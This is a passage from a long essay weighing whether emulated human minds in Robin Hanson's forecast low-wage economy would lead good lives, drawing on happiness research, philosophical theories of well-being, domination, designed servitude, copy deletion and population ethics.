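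Differences in the survey questions may also explain some of the gap. Gallup asks people to place their lives on a ladder, which may prompt them to think about rank and money. The World Values Survey, like Galbraith and colleagues, asks people how satisfied they are with life. In its latest round, national averages had no significant relation to income, but that round covered only 40 per cent of Gallup's countries. Even among the 19 small-scale sites, average satisfaction tended to be higher at the richer ones. A tenfold difference in income went with a difference of about 0.9 points, compared with 1.2 points between countries in the Gallup data. Being poor where nearly everyone is poor is probably less bad than the Burundian figures imply, but it still seems to do some harm.

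### How much income matters by itself

How much comparison with others would matter to ems depends on how much of the harm of low income it causes. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used phone prompts at random moments to ask 33,391 working Americans how they felt. Each doubling of income went with the same gain in average happiness. Among people earning less than $80,000, higher income went mainly with fewer bad feelings, while above that level it went more with an increase in good ones.

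The gains were small. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed the same data and put the difference in median happiness between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 at about five points out of 100. At that rate, someone with half another person's income would be just over one point less happy. The paper also cites an earlier survey in which a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as the difference between a weekday and a weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache. If Hanson's ems never have headaches, that might raise their happiness more than earning 100 a year (bare subsistence) instead of 400 (the top of his range) would lower it.

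That estimate favours Hanson more than it should, because it comes from Americans with jobs, hardly any of whom would have ceased to exist if they missed a payment. Income also mattered more to unhappy people. Below $100,000, happiness rose with income nearly twice as steeply for the unhappiest 5 per cent as for people around the 35th percentile of happiness. Killingsworth and colleagues found that income above $100,000 did little for the unhappiest group, but Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that they took this threshold from earlier work rather than estimating it. The dispute hardly affects ems, whose incomes would be at the low end of the scale.

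These figures also do not separate income from status, because a richer American outranks more people. When Killingsworth adjusted for how much control people felt they had over their lives, the link between income and happiness shrank by 74 per cent. This does not prove that control is the cause, because being happy may make people feel more in control. If it is the cause, equally poor ems would still suffer most of the harm of low income, because having poor neighbours would not give an em more control over her hardware.

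### Whom an em would compare herself with

Researchers outside the laboratory have usually had to assume whom people compare themselves with. The California experiment is more informative because it recorded whose pay people looked up. At the one campus where researchers asked, 87 per cent of people who visited the site because of the email looked up colleagues in their own department. Only about a quarter looked up people at other campuses or the university's best-known employees. Hanson's claim depends on ems likewise comparing themselves mainly with other poor ems who do similar work at a similar speed.

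Ems might still feel poor if they compare themselves with rich humans. Hanson expects humans to live comfortably on their investments, far from the em cities, and Caplan's review for Econlib describes them as "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". Suppose an em and all her neighbours earn 100 a year, but one per cent of the people she compares herself with are humans who live on 10,000. If she compares her pay with the group's average, which is 199, she feels as though she earns about half the normal wage. If she compares ranks, the humans make little difference because she is still near the middle. The California evidence favours the view that people compare ranks, which supports Hanson here.

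Ems would also find it hard to spend time with humans. To an em who runs at a thousand times human speed, a human's one-minute remark would last nearly 17 hours. If Luttmer is right that comparison hurts most among people who mix with each other, comparing themselves with humans should hurt ems less. But people can also compare themselves with names in a database, as they have in Norway, and an em would know who owned the hardware she rented, so she might still compare herself with the owner.

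Comparison with members of her own copy clan is a more serious problem for Hanson's claim. A human who envies a successful colleague can put the difference down to talent or schooling, but an em whose copy runs faster, earns more or has a better job knows that they had the same talent and schooling. She might find this comforting, since it means she was only unlucky, and she might take pride in the copy's success, as people do in a sister's. But people tend to compare themselves with those who are most like them, and nobody is more like her than her copies. Hanson's claim is therefore plausible if clans share their income equally, but doubtful if a few copies do much better than the rest.

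An emulation may find her own past the hardest comparison to escape. Hanson writes in *The Future of Slavery* that the first emulations will be scans of "high income human volunteers at the peak of their careers". A lawyer among them would remember being near the top of human society and would now be one of thousands of interchangeable copies. She might have a grander house than before, but she would have lost the status that came with being rare.

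Studies of people who lose income suggest that this could hurt for a long time. Christopher Boyce and colleagues (2013) found in British and German surveys that a fall in income reduced well-being more than an equal rise increased it. Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi (2016) followed almost 54,000 people in Germany and found that life satisfaction fell when people became poor and showed little sign of recovering while they stayed poor. Most of those people had not chosen to become poor, whereas the first ems would be volunteers who knew roughly what to expect. The ems would also keep their comforts, while people who become poor in Germany often lose theirs.

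Later ems might have less to miss. Hanson expects scans of promising young children to follow soon after the first volunteers, and a child has no career to remember. Ems who had worked for years on low pay might also get used to it, and copies made from them would inherit that adjustment. But if an employer went back to the lawyer's original scan, perhaps because she was at her sharpest then, each new copy would lack that adjustment and would remember being a well-paid lawyer as if it had been that morning.

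## What could still be bad about a life without hunger or pain

Suppose one of the contract lawyers in Hanson's forecast no longer compares herself with anybody, including the well-paid human she remembers being. She works twelve hours a day in a pleasant virtual office, feels no pain and enjoys drafting contracts. She earns 110 a year and pays 100 of it for hardware, energy and cooling. If she lost her job, the 10 she saved last year would keep her running for about five weeks. Nobody has ever hurt or threatened her. Whether she is badly off depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers disagree about that.

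### Pleasure, desires and lists of goods

Hedonists hold that a life is good to the extent that its pleasant experiences outweigh its unpleasant ones. The lawyer does well by this standard, because she spends most of her day doing something she enjoys. Fear of losing her hardware would make her life worse, but only while she felt it. If she is too cheerful to think about the rent, a hedonist has to say her low savings do her no harm until they run out.

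In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick attacked hedonism by imagining a machine that could give people any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. He thought people had good reason not to plug in for life, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they are. The lawyer has real clients, colleagues and contracts even though her surroundings are virtual, so Nozick's example does not show that her life is empty.

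Desire theorists think a life goes well when people get what they want, whether or not they feel anything as a result. The lawyer's position looks worse on this view because she has a human being's desires. If the woman she was copied from wanted to raise children, grow old with her husband and become a judge, the copy wants those things too, and a happy day of drafting brings her no closer to any of them. She also wants to be safe, and with five weeks' savings she is not safe even on days when she doesn't worry. A desire theorist can count these unmet desires as harms even if she is cheerful.

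Other philosophers hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. John Finnis, a legal philosopher, listed seven such goods in 1980: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reason and religion. The lawyer could have most of these. Her surroundings are beautiful and her work takes skill. Hanson also expects ems to be married and religious more often than people today, because married and religious people are more productive. But she lacks time. If she sleeps for eight hours and works for twelve, she has four left for her marriage, her religion and any play. Many parents of small children have even less free time, but they can expect to have more when their children are older.

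### What she is able to do, and who could stop her

Amartya Sen judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, which he calls their capabilities. His standard example compares a person who fasts with one who starves. Neither eats, but the one who fasts could. The lawyer and a rich em might both work twelve hours a day because they enjoy it. The rich em could take a year off and the lawyer could not, so Sen would count the lawyer as worse off even if she never wants a year off.

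In *Poverty*, Schmidtz (2024) introduces a set of essays on the subject with the thought that poor people are agents, not mouths to be fed. Hanson's list of harms that ems escape mainly concerns needs such as food, health and rest. But an em can have all her needs met and still have almost no say in what happens to her.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned Sen's idea into a list of ten capabilities that a just society must secure for everyone: life, health, bodily integrity, thought and imagination, emotional attachment, planning one's own life, belonging with others, living with nature, play, and control over one's surroundings. The lawyer is healthy, but she falls well short on control, which for Nussbaum includes being able to hold property. She also falls well short on life if she would be switched off for missing a payment. Nussbaum does not let plenty of one capability make up for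 a lack of another, so perfect health cannot compensate the lawyer for having no control over her hardware.

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher, would look at who has power over a poor emulation. He defines domination as being subject to another person's unchecked power, whether or not that person uses it. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022) introduces this idea with the example of an ideally benevolent master who never harms his servant. According to Pettit, something is still wrong, because the servant is at the master's mercy and has to stay in his favor.

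Whoever owns the lawyer's machine could pause her, copy her, read her thoughts or double her rent. Competition between landlords would protect her from the rent increase, since an em can move to another machine by sending a file, but it would do much less to stop the owner from pausing or copying her. To prevent that, she would need enforceable rights, strong encryption or a machine of her own. A pay rise would help her only if she could buy one of these with it. An em who earned 110 and owned her machine would be poor but much freer than one who earned 400 and was still dominated by an unaccountable landlord.

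Pettit's idea does not cover everything that is wrong with the lawyer's position. Her pay is low because thousands of copies will do the job for the same money, and no one person decided that. Pettit does not think an impersonal market can dominate anyone. Some later writers in his tradition, such as Alex Gourevitch, reply that employers as a group dominate workers who must sell their labour to one employer or another. If they are right, the lawyer is dominated even if many firms compete to hire her.

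### Likings that fit narrow options

The lawyer could answer all these critics by saying that she likes her life. Sen and Nussbaum would not find this conclusive, because people with few options often come to want only what they can get. Philosophers call these wants adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book about such preferences, takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Sen worries that people in lasting hardship learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so their satisfaction hides how much they lack. The pavement dwellers in Calcutta who were pleased with their food may have been an example.

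The lawyer resembles the fox if she grew to like contracts during years when she could afford to do nothing else. But if she loved the work as a human with plenty of other choices, and investors copied her for that reason, her preference is no more suspect than any other lawyer's. Selection still makes the contentment of ems as a whole hard to interpret, because investors who copy only people who are happy with narrow lives will get a contented population, however much is missing from those lives.

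In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that no mind capable of informed consent should work without giving it. They also think consent is not always enough, for example when someone has engineered it, or when an unusually compliant individual meets market demand by copying itself into a huge exploited underclass. The second example resembles Hanson's forecast, in which the lawyer willing to accept 105 displaces the one who holds out for 140. Bostrom and Shulman add that nobody should create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation.

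Engineers might also give an em her liking for the work. Philosophers have debated a purer case, an artificial person designed from scratch to enjoy serving others. Petersen defends making such people in *Designing People to Serve*. He imagines a machine that can produce a person with any inborn desires, and asks which people it would be wrong to make. Evolution might one day produce humans with a powerful inborn love of mathematics, and nobody would call them unfree. The machine could make a duplicate of one of them, and Petersen finds it very odd to call the duplicate less free when the two are physically identical. He then argues that the strength and origin of a desire affect freedom in the same way whether the desire is for mathematics or for doing laundry.

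Petersen replies that the launderers pursue their own ends while serving other people's, so they are not mere tools. He also points out that humans have strong inborn desires, such as hunger, and can sometimes reason their way out of acting on them, as Gandhi did. The launderers could have the same ability. John Stuart Mill thought that the higher of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who have tried both, and Petersen argues that a launderer might try Shakespeare and still prefer laundry. He admits that something about the idea still feels "ethically fishy", but he gives the feeling little weight because such gut reactions have a poor record.

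Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that making a machine that wants to serve would damage its autonomy, even if it is joyful and could leave at any time. Part of his case is that the servant has no aims independent of somebody else's. It wants to vacuum, for example, only because a human wants a clean room. He compares it to a wife, described by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who chooses her clothes, her guests and everything else to suit her husband. Bales thinks that she lacks self-respect, and that a servant with no other desires lacks it more deeply. He draws on Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who object especially to machines that would give up their existence to satisfy a trivial human wish, because they think such a machine fails to recognise that it matters as much as the people it serves.

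The rest of Petersen's case is about where the desires came from. He borrows an example from Alfred Mele in which Ann is a hard-working graduate student and Beth is not, until a dean hypnotises Beth into becoming Ann's psychological twin. Most people would say that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds now work alike. If so, Petersen cannot assume that exact duplicates are equally free. But Beth had other desires that the dean overrode, and Petersen says that brainwashing a person is different from creating one. The example shows that the history of a person's desires can affect whether they are autonomous, but it doesn't show that being designed has this effect.

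An em who has never been tweaked is more like Ann. Her love of contracts is her own, and she has many wishes that have nothing to do with her clients, so much of Bales's argument does not apply to her. If engineers tweak an em's brain to make her love contracts, she is more like Beth, because they have changed a person who already had a life and wishes. Petersen's defence would not cover such a change. Chomanski also argues against making obedient servants in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019), but blames the wife's obsessiveness for her loss of autonomy. Bales thinks this misses the point in her case, but it might apply to an em who thinks about contracts from morning to night.

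Petersen and Bales both discuss servants who can stop working. Petersen says it would be wrong to make the launderers continue if they lost their taste for laundry, and that if the laundry ran out, people would owe them some unnecessarily dirty clothes. Nobody owes the lawyer any contracts, so if she tires of them or her clients stop needing them, she has five weeks to find something else. Even on the strongest defence of willing servants, then, her insecurity is a wrong that somebody should put right.

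### Whether leisure matters if nobody misses it

In his *Book Review* of Hanson's forecast, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objects to a world of people who are happy working eighteen hours a day, though he grants that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds. He points out that *Brave New World* also has full employment and enough food, and that such stories are meant to show that people value more than material security. He accepts that his own values may be provincial and arbitrary, but still wants to defend them.

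He also describes how an employer could give ems holidays while losing almost no work. One em takes a holiday every day. Each morning the firm makes a thousand copies of her, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, but at any moment 99.9 per cent of the firm's ems are working. Such an em would honestly report that she had had a wonderful life, although she and her copies spent almost all their hours working. Hedonists would care only whether those working hours were pleasant, but anyone who counts play itself as part of a good life has to decide whether remembering it is enough.

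In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that most of the people we respect and celebrate are workaholics. His example is Alexander, who has a demanding full-time job and still writes long, careful essays. Hanson argues that if Alexander saw value only in leisure, he would have to think most of his own life worthless. Hanson also doubts that competition would leave ems with nothing but work, because breaks make people more productive, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love and sex help people form useful relationships.

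The reply works against anyone who thinks a life absorbed in work cannot be good, but it is weaker as a defence of the lawyer's life. Nobody assigns Alexander his essays, and he could stop writing them without losing his house. A reader who commented on Hanson's post defined leisure as time to work on whatever one chooses, whether or not anyone will buy the result. By that definition, Alexander has a great deal of leisure, because writing his essays counts. The lawyer has four hours a day, and only if her employer doesn't need her then. People admire workaholics partly for what they chose to work on, whereas most ems would be working on whatever sold.

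Alexander's darker worry is that employers might drug ems into constant attention or take control of their brains' reward centres. Hanson answers that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive, at least early in the em era, but says he can offer no long-term assurances. That is a large concession, because competing employers would keep looking for tweaks to ems' minds after the early years.

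### Ending a copy after a day's work

Most ems would run too briefly to be bothered by a lack of holidays. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says that most would be "spurs", copies that run for a few hours and then end or retire.

Suppose the lawyer copies herself at eight in the morning. The copy drafts a contract and ends at six, and the lawyer carries on with her life. Hanson expects ems to think of the copy's end as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as a death. Similarly, some patients stay awake under sedation and talk to the surgeon but remember nothing afterwards, and nobody thinks that a person died when the drug wore off.

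Like the patient, who remembers everything up to the injection and nothing of the next hour, the lawyer remembers everything up to eight o'clock and nothing of what her copy did. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is whether someone carries on a person's memories, plans and character. If he was right, the copy loses ten hours and keeps the rest. But the patient has the same brain before and after the operation, whereas the lawyer was having a different day elsewhere while her copy worked. People who think survival requires one continuous brain or one unbroken stream of experience will say the copy dies at six.

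Reason's reviewer takes something like that view. He quotes Hanson's remark that deleting a copy made a few hours ago could usually be seen as a rather small loss, and objects that every copy would be fully aware and have its own identity. He expects some copies to resist. Even on Parfit's view, the loss grows with time. A copy who had run for ten years, made friends and changed her mind about her marriage would have little reason to feel that the original was carrying on her life.

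For a hedonist, whether ending the copy is bad depends on how the hardware is used next. The copy loses any pleasant hours she would have had, but if another cheerful copy uses the machine that evening, there is just as much pleasure as before. Many people will find this a good reason to doubt hedonism, because the same reasoning would apply to replacing the lawyer herself.

Hanson expects ems to be calm about ending copies. In *Ems Like Alters?* he argues that they will adopt whatever attitude to it makes their clans most productive. He compares copies to the "alters" of people with multiple personalities, which he says therapists get rid of as quickly as possible without public protest. Many therapists would say they try to join the personalities together, which weakens the comparison.

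His explanation also makes ems' calm weaker evidence that ending copies is harmless. If ems accept the ending of copies because acceptance is profitable, they would accept it whether or not it harmed the copies. The same essay lists genocide, mass slavery and the killing of unproductive old people among the things that people in poor cultures have accepted. Calm does prevent dread, though. An em who sees deletion at six o'clock as the start of a forgotten evening will not spend the afternoon dreading it, provided nobody uses deletion as a threat.

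### Retiring at a thousandth of human speed

The lawyer can stop working without ending if she is willing to run very slowly. Alexander gives an example that happens to fit her savings exactly. Let C be the yearly cost of running at human speed, W her savings and r the interest rate. She can live on the interest for ever at a speed of

s = rW / C

If she has savings of 10, earns 1 per cent interest a year and costs 100 a year to run at human speed, she can retire at a thousandth of that speed. Her interest is 0.10 a year, which pays for a thousandth of her usual hardware. One year of saving is therefore enough to fund a retirement with no fixed end.

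But she would experience only one week every nineteen calendar years. A husband who stayed at human speed could grow old and die within a month of her time. Running slowly does not make each week of experience cheaper, so she could instead spend the 10 at once on about 36 days at full speed.

Slow retirement gives her more expected experience than spending the money at once only if the interest rate is higher than the yearly risk of disaster. If h is the fixed chance each calendar year that a war, a bankruptcy or a change in the law destroys her, she can expect to last 1/h calendar years. That gives her s/h years of experience, or (W/C) × (r/h), while spending the money at once gives her about W/C. If both r and h are 1 per cent, she can expect about 36 days either way. If h is 10 per cent instead, she can expect less than four days from slow retirement.

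One per cent is a very low return for an economy that Hanson expects to double every month or so, and a higher return would let the retired lawyer run faster. But the speed of that economy also raises the risk of upheaval. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property happen as often as they have in history, but on a digital timescale, anyone hoping for a normal human lifespan would have to survive an implausible number of them. Suppose a typical working em experiences one such upheaval every hundred years. Hanson expects those ems to run at a thousand times human speed, so the upheavals would come about every 36 days by the calendar, or every 53 minutes of the retired lawyer's own time.

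Alexander also describes a retirement lottery. If a thousand copies pool their savings of 10 each, the interest pays for one of them to live at full human speed, and the other 999 end. This buys the same total experience as a thousand slow retirements, one year per calendar year. An em who thinks of ending as forgetting might prefer the lottery because the winner can keep up with human friends, but one who thinks of it as death would be accepting a 99.9 per cent chance of dying on the day she retired.

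### Whether wanting to live shows that life is good

Hanson often judges a life by whether the person living it finds it worth living. He used this standard in an online exchange to challenge Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who disliked the prospect of an em economy. He said Armstrong seemed to think that typical animals, and typical humans in history, had lives not worth living and would have been better off never existing. Someone with that view, Hanson said, would naturally want the future to belong to people much like himself. He added that any competitive future contains a great deal of death if one defines death broadly enough, but that ems need not feel terror at it, because terror depends on how people think about what is coming.

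Armstrong answered that he would rather those lives had been better than more numerous. He denied wanting a future of people like himself, and said he would gladly accept a world without mathematicians, men or any copy of him if that would avoid one with little choice, frequent death and possibly a lot of pain. Hanson replied that, even if they disagreed about how to weigh the number of lives against their quality, his analysis could help Armstrong find policies that might push the future toward what Armstrong preferred.

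Armstrong had the stronger argument here. A person can think that medieval peasants had lives worth living and still object to returning everyone to their condition. Hanson's challenge would work only against someone who claimed that ems' lives were not worth living, and Armstrong's objection did not depend on that claim.

Others in the discussion doubted that wanting to live shows even that much. One knew several people who stayed alive to improve the world, although they thought their lives were not worth living. A translator with a much-loved husband and cat did not want to die, but could not tell whether the good in 56 years had outweighed the bad, and saw no reason to create another person to live the same life. Fear of dying and concern for other people can make someone want to continue a life that is bad on balance.

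Wanting to live is still some evidence that a life is good, and its strength depends on how much more often people with good lives want to go on than people with bad ones. Suppose 95 per cent of people with good lives want to go on living, and 60 per cent of people with bad lives do. If someone's life is equally likely to be good or bad, learning that she wants to live raises the chance that it is good from 50 to about 61 per cent. But if investors copy only people who would want to live under almost any conditions, nearly all ems will want to live whether their lives are good or bad, and learning that an em wants to live will leave the chance at about 50 per cent.

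Hanson expects ems usually to have a right to suicide. If an em is free to end its life and doesn't, that is better evidence that its life is worth living than if it had no choice. Selection weakens this evidence too, since clans whose members often chose to end would get fewer copies. How ems feel from hour to hour would be more informative, because investors select directly for willingness to live and work, and only indirectly for enjoyment. Hanson thinks this indirect selection for enjoyment would be strong, since productive people tend to be happier.

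### Adding trillions of lives

Another participant pressed Hanson to compare the em era with life now. Hanson said it would add trillions of ems with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway. He said the ems' quality of life would be similar to the humans', and that this sounded good to him. Whether it is good depends partly on how one counts the interests of people who would not otherwise exist.

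Suppose there are 10 billion humans whose lives are worth 10 units each, where a life worth zero is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The table shows what happens on four views if 10 trillion ems join them with lives worth 1 unit each.

| View | How it ranks outcomes | Humans only | Humans and ems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Add up everyone's well-being | 100 billion | 10,100 billion | Far better |
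| Average | Divide the total by the number of people | 10 | About 1 | Far worse |
| Critical level | Subtract 2 units from each life, then add | 80 billion | −9,920 billion | Far worse |
| Person-affecting | Count only people who would exist anyway | 100 billion | 100 billion | No difference |

If Hanson is right that the ems' lives would be as good as the humans', the average stays at 10 and the em era is better even on the critical-level view. The verdict therefore depends heavily on how good the lawyer's life is, especially on the total view. If each em's life were worth −1 instead of 1, the total would fall to −9,900 billion, and the em era would be a larger catastrophe than any in human history.

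Many philosophers reject the total view because it implies that a large enough number of lives barely worth living would be better than billions of excellent ones, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, a LessWrong post, asks whether happy regions should produce ten times as many babies with a tenth of the quality of life. Its author does not want more copies of himself to exist, but wants as large a share as possible of those that do to be happy. Cryonics magazine (2017) describes an alternative to Hanson's forecast, an "Age of Emp" (short for empathy), with fewer ems who each fare better. On the total view, this would be an improvement only if the gain to each em made up for there being fewer of them.

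The total view would also change what humans could claim. In the example, the ems have a hundred times as much total well-being as the humans. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds might have superhumanly strong claims to resources, partly because mass production could make their total benefit so large.

In *Choices*, a chapter of his book, Hanson judges the em world by more than total well-being. He cites a study by Paul Bain and colleagues (2013) of how people judge possible futures for 2050. Participants cared mostly about how warm, honest and friendly future people would be, and very little about pleasure, poverty or freedom. Hanson thinks the em world would do well by that standard, but he also suggests that people judge the far future this way partly to make a good impression. And we can't tell how well the lawyer's own life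 is going from how friendly her colleagues are.

Creating someone can also be wrong even if the resulting life is worth living. Bales uses Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child only in order to sell it into slavery. The child may be glad to exist, and would not have existed without the sale, but the couple still wrong the child. Petersen warns against taking this too far, because if it were wrong to add any worthwhile life that fell short of the best possible, humans would have to stop having children as soon as someone could make happier people. Kavka's couple are still at fault, since they arrange the slavery that makes the child's life bad. An investor who copies the lawyer is in a similar position if he could have given the copy secure hardware at little cost but chose to keep her dependent on him.

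## Whether minds can work hard without suffering

How good an em economy would be depends heavily on how the lawyer feels during her twelve-hour workday. If she could draft contracts well only under strain or fear, her beautiful office would not help her much. Evidence from humans suggests that hard, skilled work does not require pain, but it is much harder to say whether the most profitable state of mind would be happy.

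### How fully efficient work might feel

The best-known discussion is the philosopher Bostrom's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), a blog repost of a passage from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He warns readers not to ask how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their families. He considers it a little more relevant that most living people call themselves "quite happy" or "very happy", with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4.

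But those answers describe whole lives, and people enjoy work less than the rest of life. Alex Bryson and George MacKerron (2017) used a phone app to ask people in Britain, at random moments, what they were doing and how they felt. Of 40 activities, paid work ranked second lowest for happiness, above only being ill in bed.

Bostrom thinks human averages are largely irrelevant, because engineers could adjust an em's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. In a competitive economy the owners of capital would choose the adjustment, so ems would feel whatever made them most productive. If that is "joyful eagerness", the em era could be close to paradise. But most jobs might be done best with a sullen or anxious determination to avoid mistakes. Bostrom suggests that cheerfulness may have evolved partly to impress other people, since a cheerful person seems healthy, popular and confident.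 In that case humans are more cheerful than their work requires, and competition could make ems less so. In his worst case, a worker on a steep treadmill has another 49 years to go without a break before she dies.

He claims only that nobody knows any of this to be unlikely, not that it is likely. He therefore wants somebody to keep the power to intervene, and wants ems to have a way to end their lives if things go permanently wrong. He also thinks later artificial minds, less like human brains, might have a motivation system without pleasure or pain.

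The argument assumes that moods are easy to adjust. Hanson expects only a limited set of tweaks while ems are new, so the first ems would probably feel much as the people they were copied from would have felt in the same job. Bostrom's worry becomes more serious the longer the em era lasts.

### People who feel no pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. James Cox and colleagues (2006) studied six of them, from three families in northern Pakistan, and traced the condition to a gene that pain nerves need to send signals. All six could feel touch, warmth and cold, and their parents and teachers thought their intelligence was normal. But they had bitten their lips and tongues as small children, and two had lost the end of the tongue. Most had broken bones or bone infections that nobody noticed until they limped or stopped using a limb. Another boy, who first drew the researchers' attention,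 performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died before he was fourteen, after jumping off a roof.

These people lack a warning of injury, but an em in a virtual office does not need one. It has no tongue to bite, and a backup limits what an accident can destroy. An em that operated a robot would need some signal of damage to the machine, but the signal might not have to hurt.

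The surgeon Paul Brand treated leprosy patients who had lost the feeling in their hands. His team built gloves with sensors that sounded an alarm when the wearer pressed too hard, but the patients ignored it. The team then replaced the alarm with an electric shock, and patients switched the device off when they wanted to finish what they were doing. Brand concluded, in *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993, with Philip Yancey), that the warning had to hurt and that the patient must not be able to turn it off. This is good evidence that pain, unlike a beep, overrides what a person wants to do. But the em's employer could more simply make the robot arm stop by itself.

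An em that felt no bodily pain could still feel dread or misery, but one woman seems to have largely escaped all three. Abdella Habib and colleagues (2019) described a 66-year-old in Scotland who had felt almost no pain from childbirth, surgery or burns, and who scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. Her genes give her unusually high levels of anandamide, a substance made by the body that acts somewhat like cannabis. She had worked as a teacher, so a person can do a demanding job with very little pain or fear. However, she also reported frequent memory lapses, such as losing a word in mid-sentence, which could be a problem for an em copied from her to do work such as drafting contracts.

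### Happiness as a measuring device

If people can work without pain, it is puzzling that evolution gave them so much of it. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as an instrument that helps people choose between actions. They assume that a brain can produce only a limited range of feeling and cannot detect very small differences in how happy it expects an action to make it. Under those limits, the best use of the range is to put all of it where it separates doing one's best from doing slightly worse:

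V = 1 if y ≥ ŷ, and V = 0 if y < ŷ

Here V is happiness, y is what a person achieves, and ŷ is a benchmark, the best forecast of what she would achieve if she did her best. The benchmark moves as conditions change, and in the simplest example it equals what she achieved last time. A lawyer who usually drafts ten contracts a day is happy on the day she drafts twelve, but the next day the benchmark is twelve and she is disappointed with eleven. In the long run her happiness depends only on luck, and if good and bad luck are equally common, she is happy half the time.

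The same theory gives little reason to expect that a virtual palace would keep anyone happy for long, but it is more encouraging about envy. When Rayo and Becker add other people to the model, the benchmark becomes a person's own past result plus the latest change in her peers' average. The lawyer is therefore hurt when a colleague overtakes her, but not by a colleague who has always been ahead. If ems kept this feature of human brains, the pain of having a more successful copy should fade.

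Rayo and Becker's model doesn't require anyone to suffer. They set happiness between 0 and 1 for convenience, and other limits would give the same results. A mind whose feelings ran from mild contentment to delight would rank actions just as well as one whose feelings ran from agony to relief. Some writers call the first arrangement "gradients of bliss". *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* asks whether engineers could build minds that way and leaves the question open. The model does rule out constant bliss for a worker who relies on her feelings for guidance, because a lawyer who felt equally wonderful about every clause could not use that feeling to tell good clauses from bad ones.

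According to an appendix to the paper, humans may not live at the pleasant end of the range because the body works best at some neutral level of happiness, and any departure from it, in either direction, does harm. If good and bad luck balance out, people would then feel neutral on average. An em has no heart or blood sugar to protect, so it would avoid some of that harm, although an extreme mood could still disrupt its simulated brain.

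Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, also start from the cost of feelings. They corrected an earlier model of Ng's, which had concluded that suffering probably outweighs enjoyment in nature, and found that the corrected version leaves the answer open. In their illustration, evolution gets the most motivation out of a fixed budget when

αC(E) + 1 = n(αC(S) + 1)

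C(E) and C(S) are the resources an animal uses to enjoy a success and to suffer over a failure, α measures how well resources produce feeling, and n is the number of failures per success. The intensity of each feeling is the natural logarithm of its side of the equation, leaving out n. The rarer feeling is therefore more intense, because an intense feeling uses fewer resources overall when it seldom occurs.

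Suppose a mind built on this principle succeeds at four tasks in five, so that n is a quarter. If α is 1 and the budget is 3 units per task, each success feels like +0.92 and each failure like −2.30. The average is +0.27, so the work would be pleasant overall, but the occasional failure would hurt badly.

This reasoning applies best to feelings about single events. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* points out that hunger and anxiety differ because they direct attention for as long as something needs to change. An animal that got used to hunger would stop looking for food. The lawyer's worry about having five weeks' savings works the same way, so it might not fade as the pleasure of a nice office does. The essay adds that evolution can leave chronic pain in place, because an animal in pain can often still breed, but eliminates chronic bliss, because a blissful animal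 neglects what it needs to survive. An em who was blissful only while she worked would not have that problem.

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, argues that pain seems stronger than pleasure because of evolution. A deadly injury can hurt more than sex pleases because an animal loses far more offspring by dying than it gains from one mating. He expects that hardware designed purely to produce feeling would yield as much pleasure as pain per unit of energy. A commenter objected that stimulating a nerve can easily cause horrific pain, while pleasure is hard to cause. Shulman replied that evolution wired pain directly to certain nerves because damage happens at one spot and is easy to detect, and that designers of artificial minds need not copy this. Knutsson (2017) questions Shulman's case for symmetry but does not dispute that minds could feel both pleasure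 and pain more intensely than humans do.

Shulman was writing about matter arranged to produce feelings, not about workers. An em copies an evolved human brain, in which severe pain is still easier to produce than lasting joy. His argument therefore gives more hope for minds designed later than for the first ems.

### Cheerful workers and their output

Experiments on mood test Bostrom's question more directly. Andrew Oswald, Eugenio Proto and Daniel Sgroi (2015) ran four experiments with more than 700 participants, in which students added up sets of five two-digit numbers for ten minutes and were paid for each correct answer. In three of the experiments, a randomly chosen group was first cheered up with a comedy clip or with snacks and drinks. These students got about 12 per cent more done than the others, attempting more sums with about the same accuracy. In the fourth, students who had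 recently suffered a death or serious illness in the family got less done.

Ten minutes of arithmetic is very little like a job. *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* (Bellet, De Neve and Ward, 2020) followed about 1,800 sales workers at 11 British Telecom call centres for six months. Every Thursday, the workers clicked one of five faces in an email to report how happy they had felt that week. Since good sales can also cheer people up, the researchers used local weather to isolate the effect of mood on sales. Bad weather near a call centre made its workers less happy, but customers called from all over the country, so local weather should not have changed what they wanted to buy.

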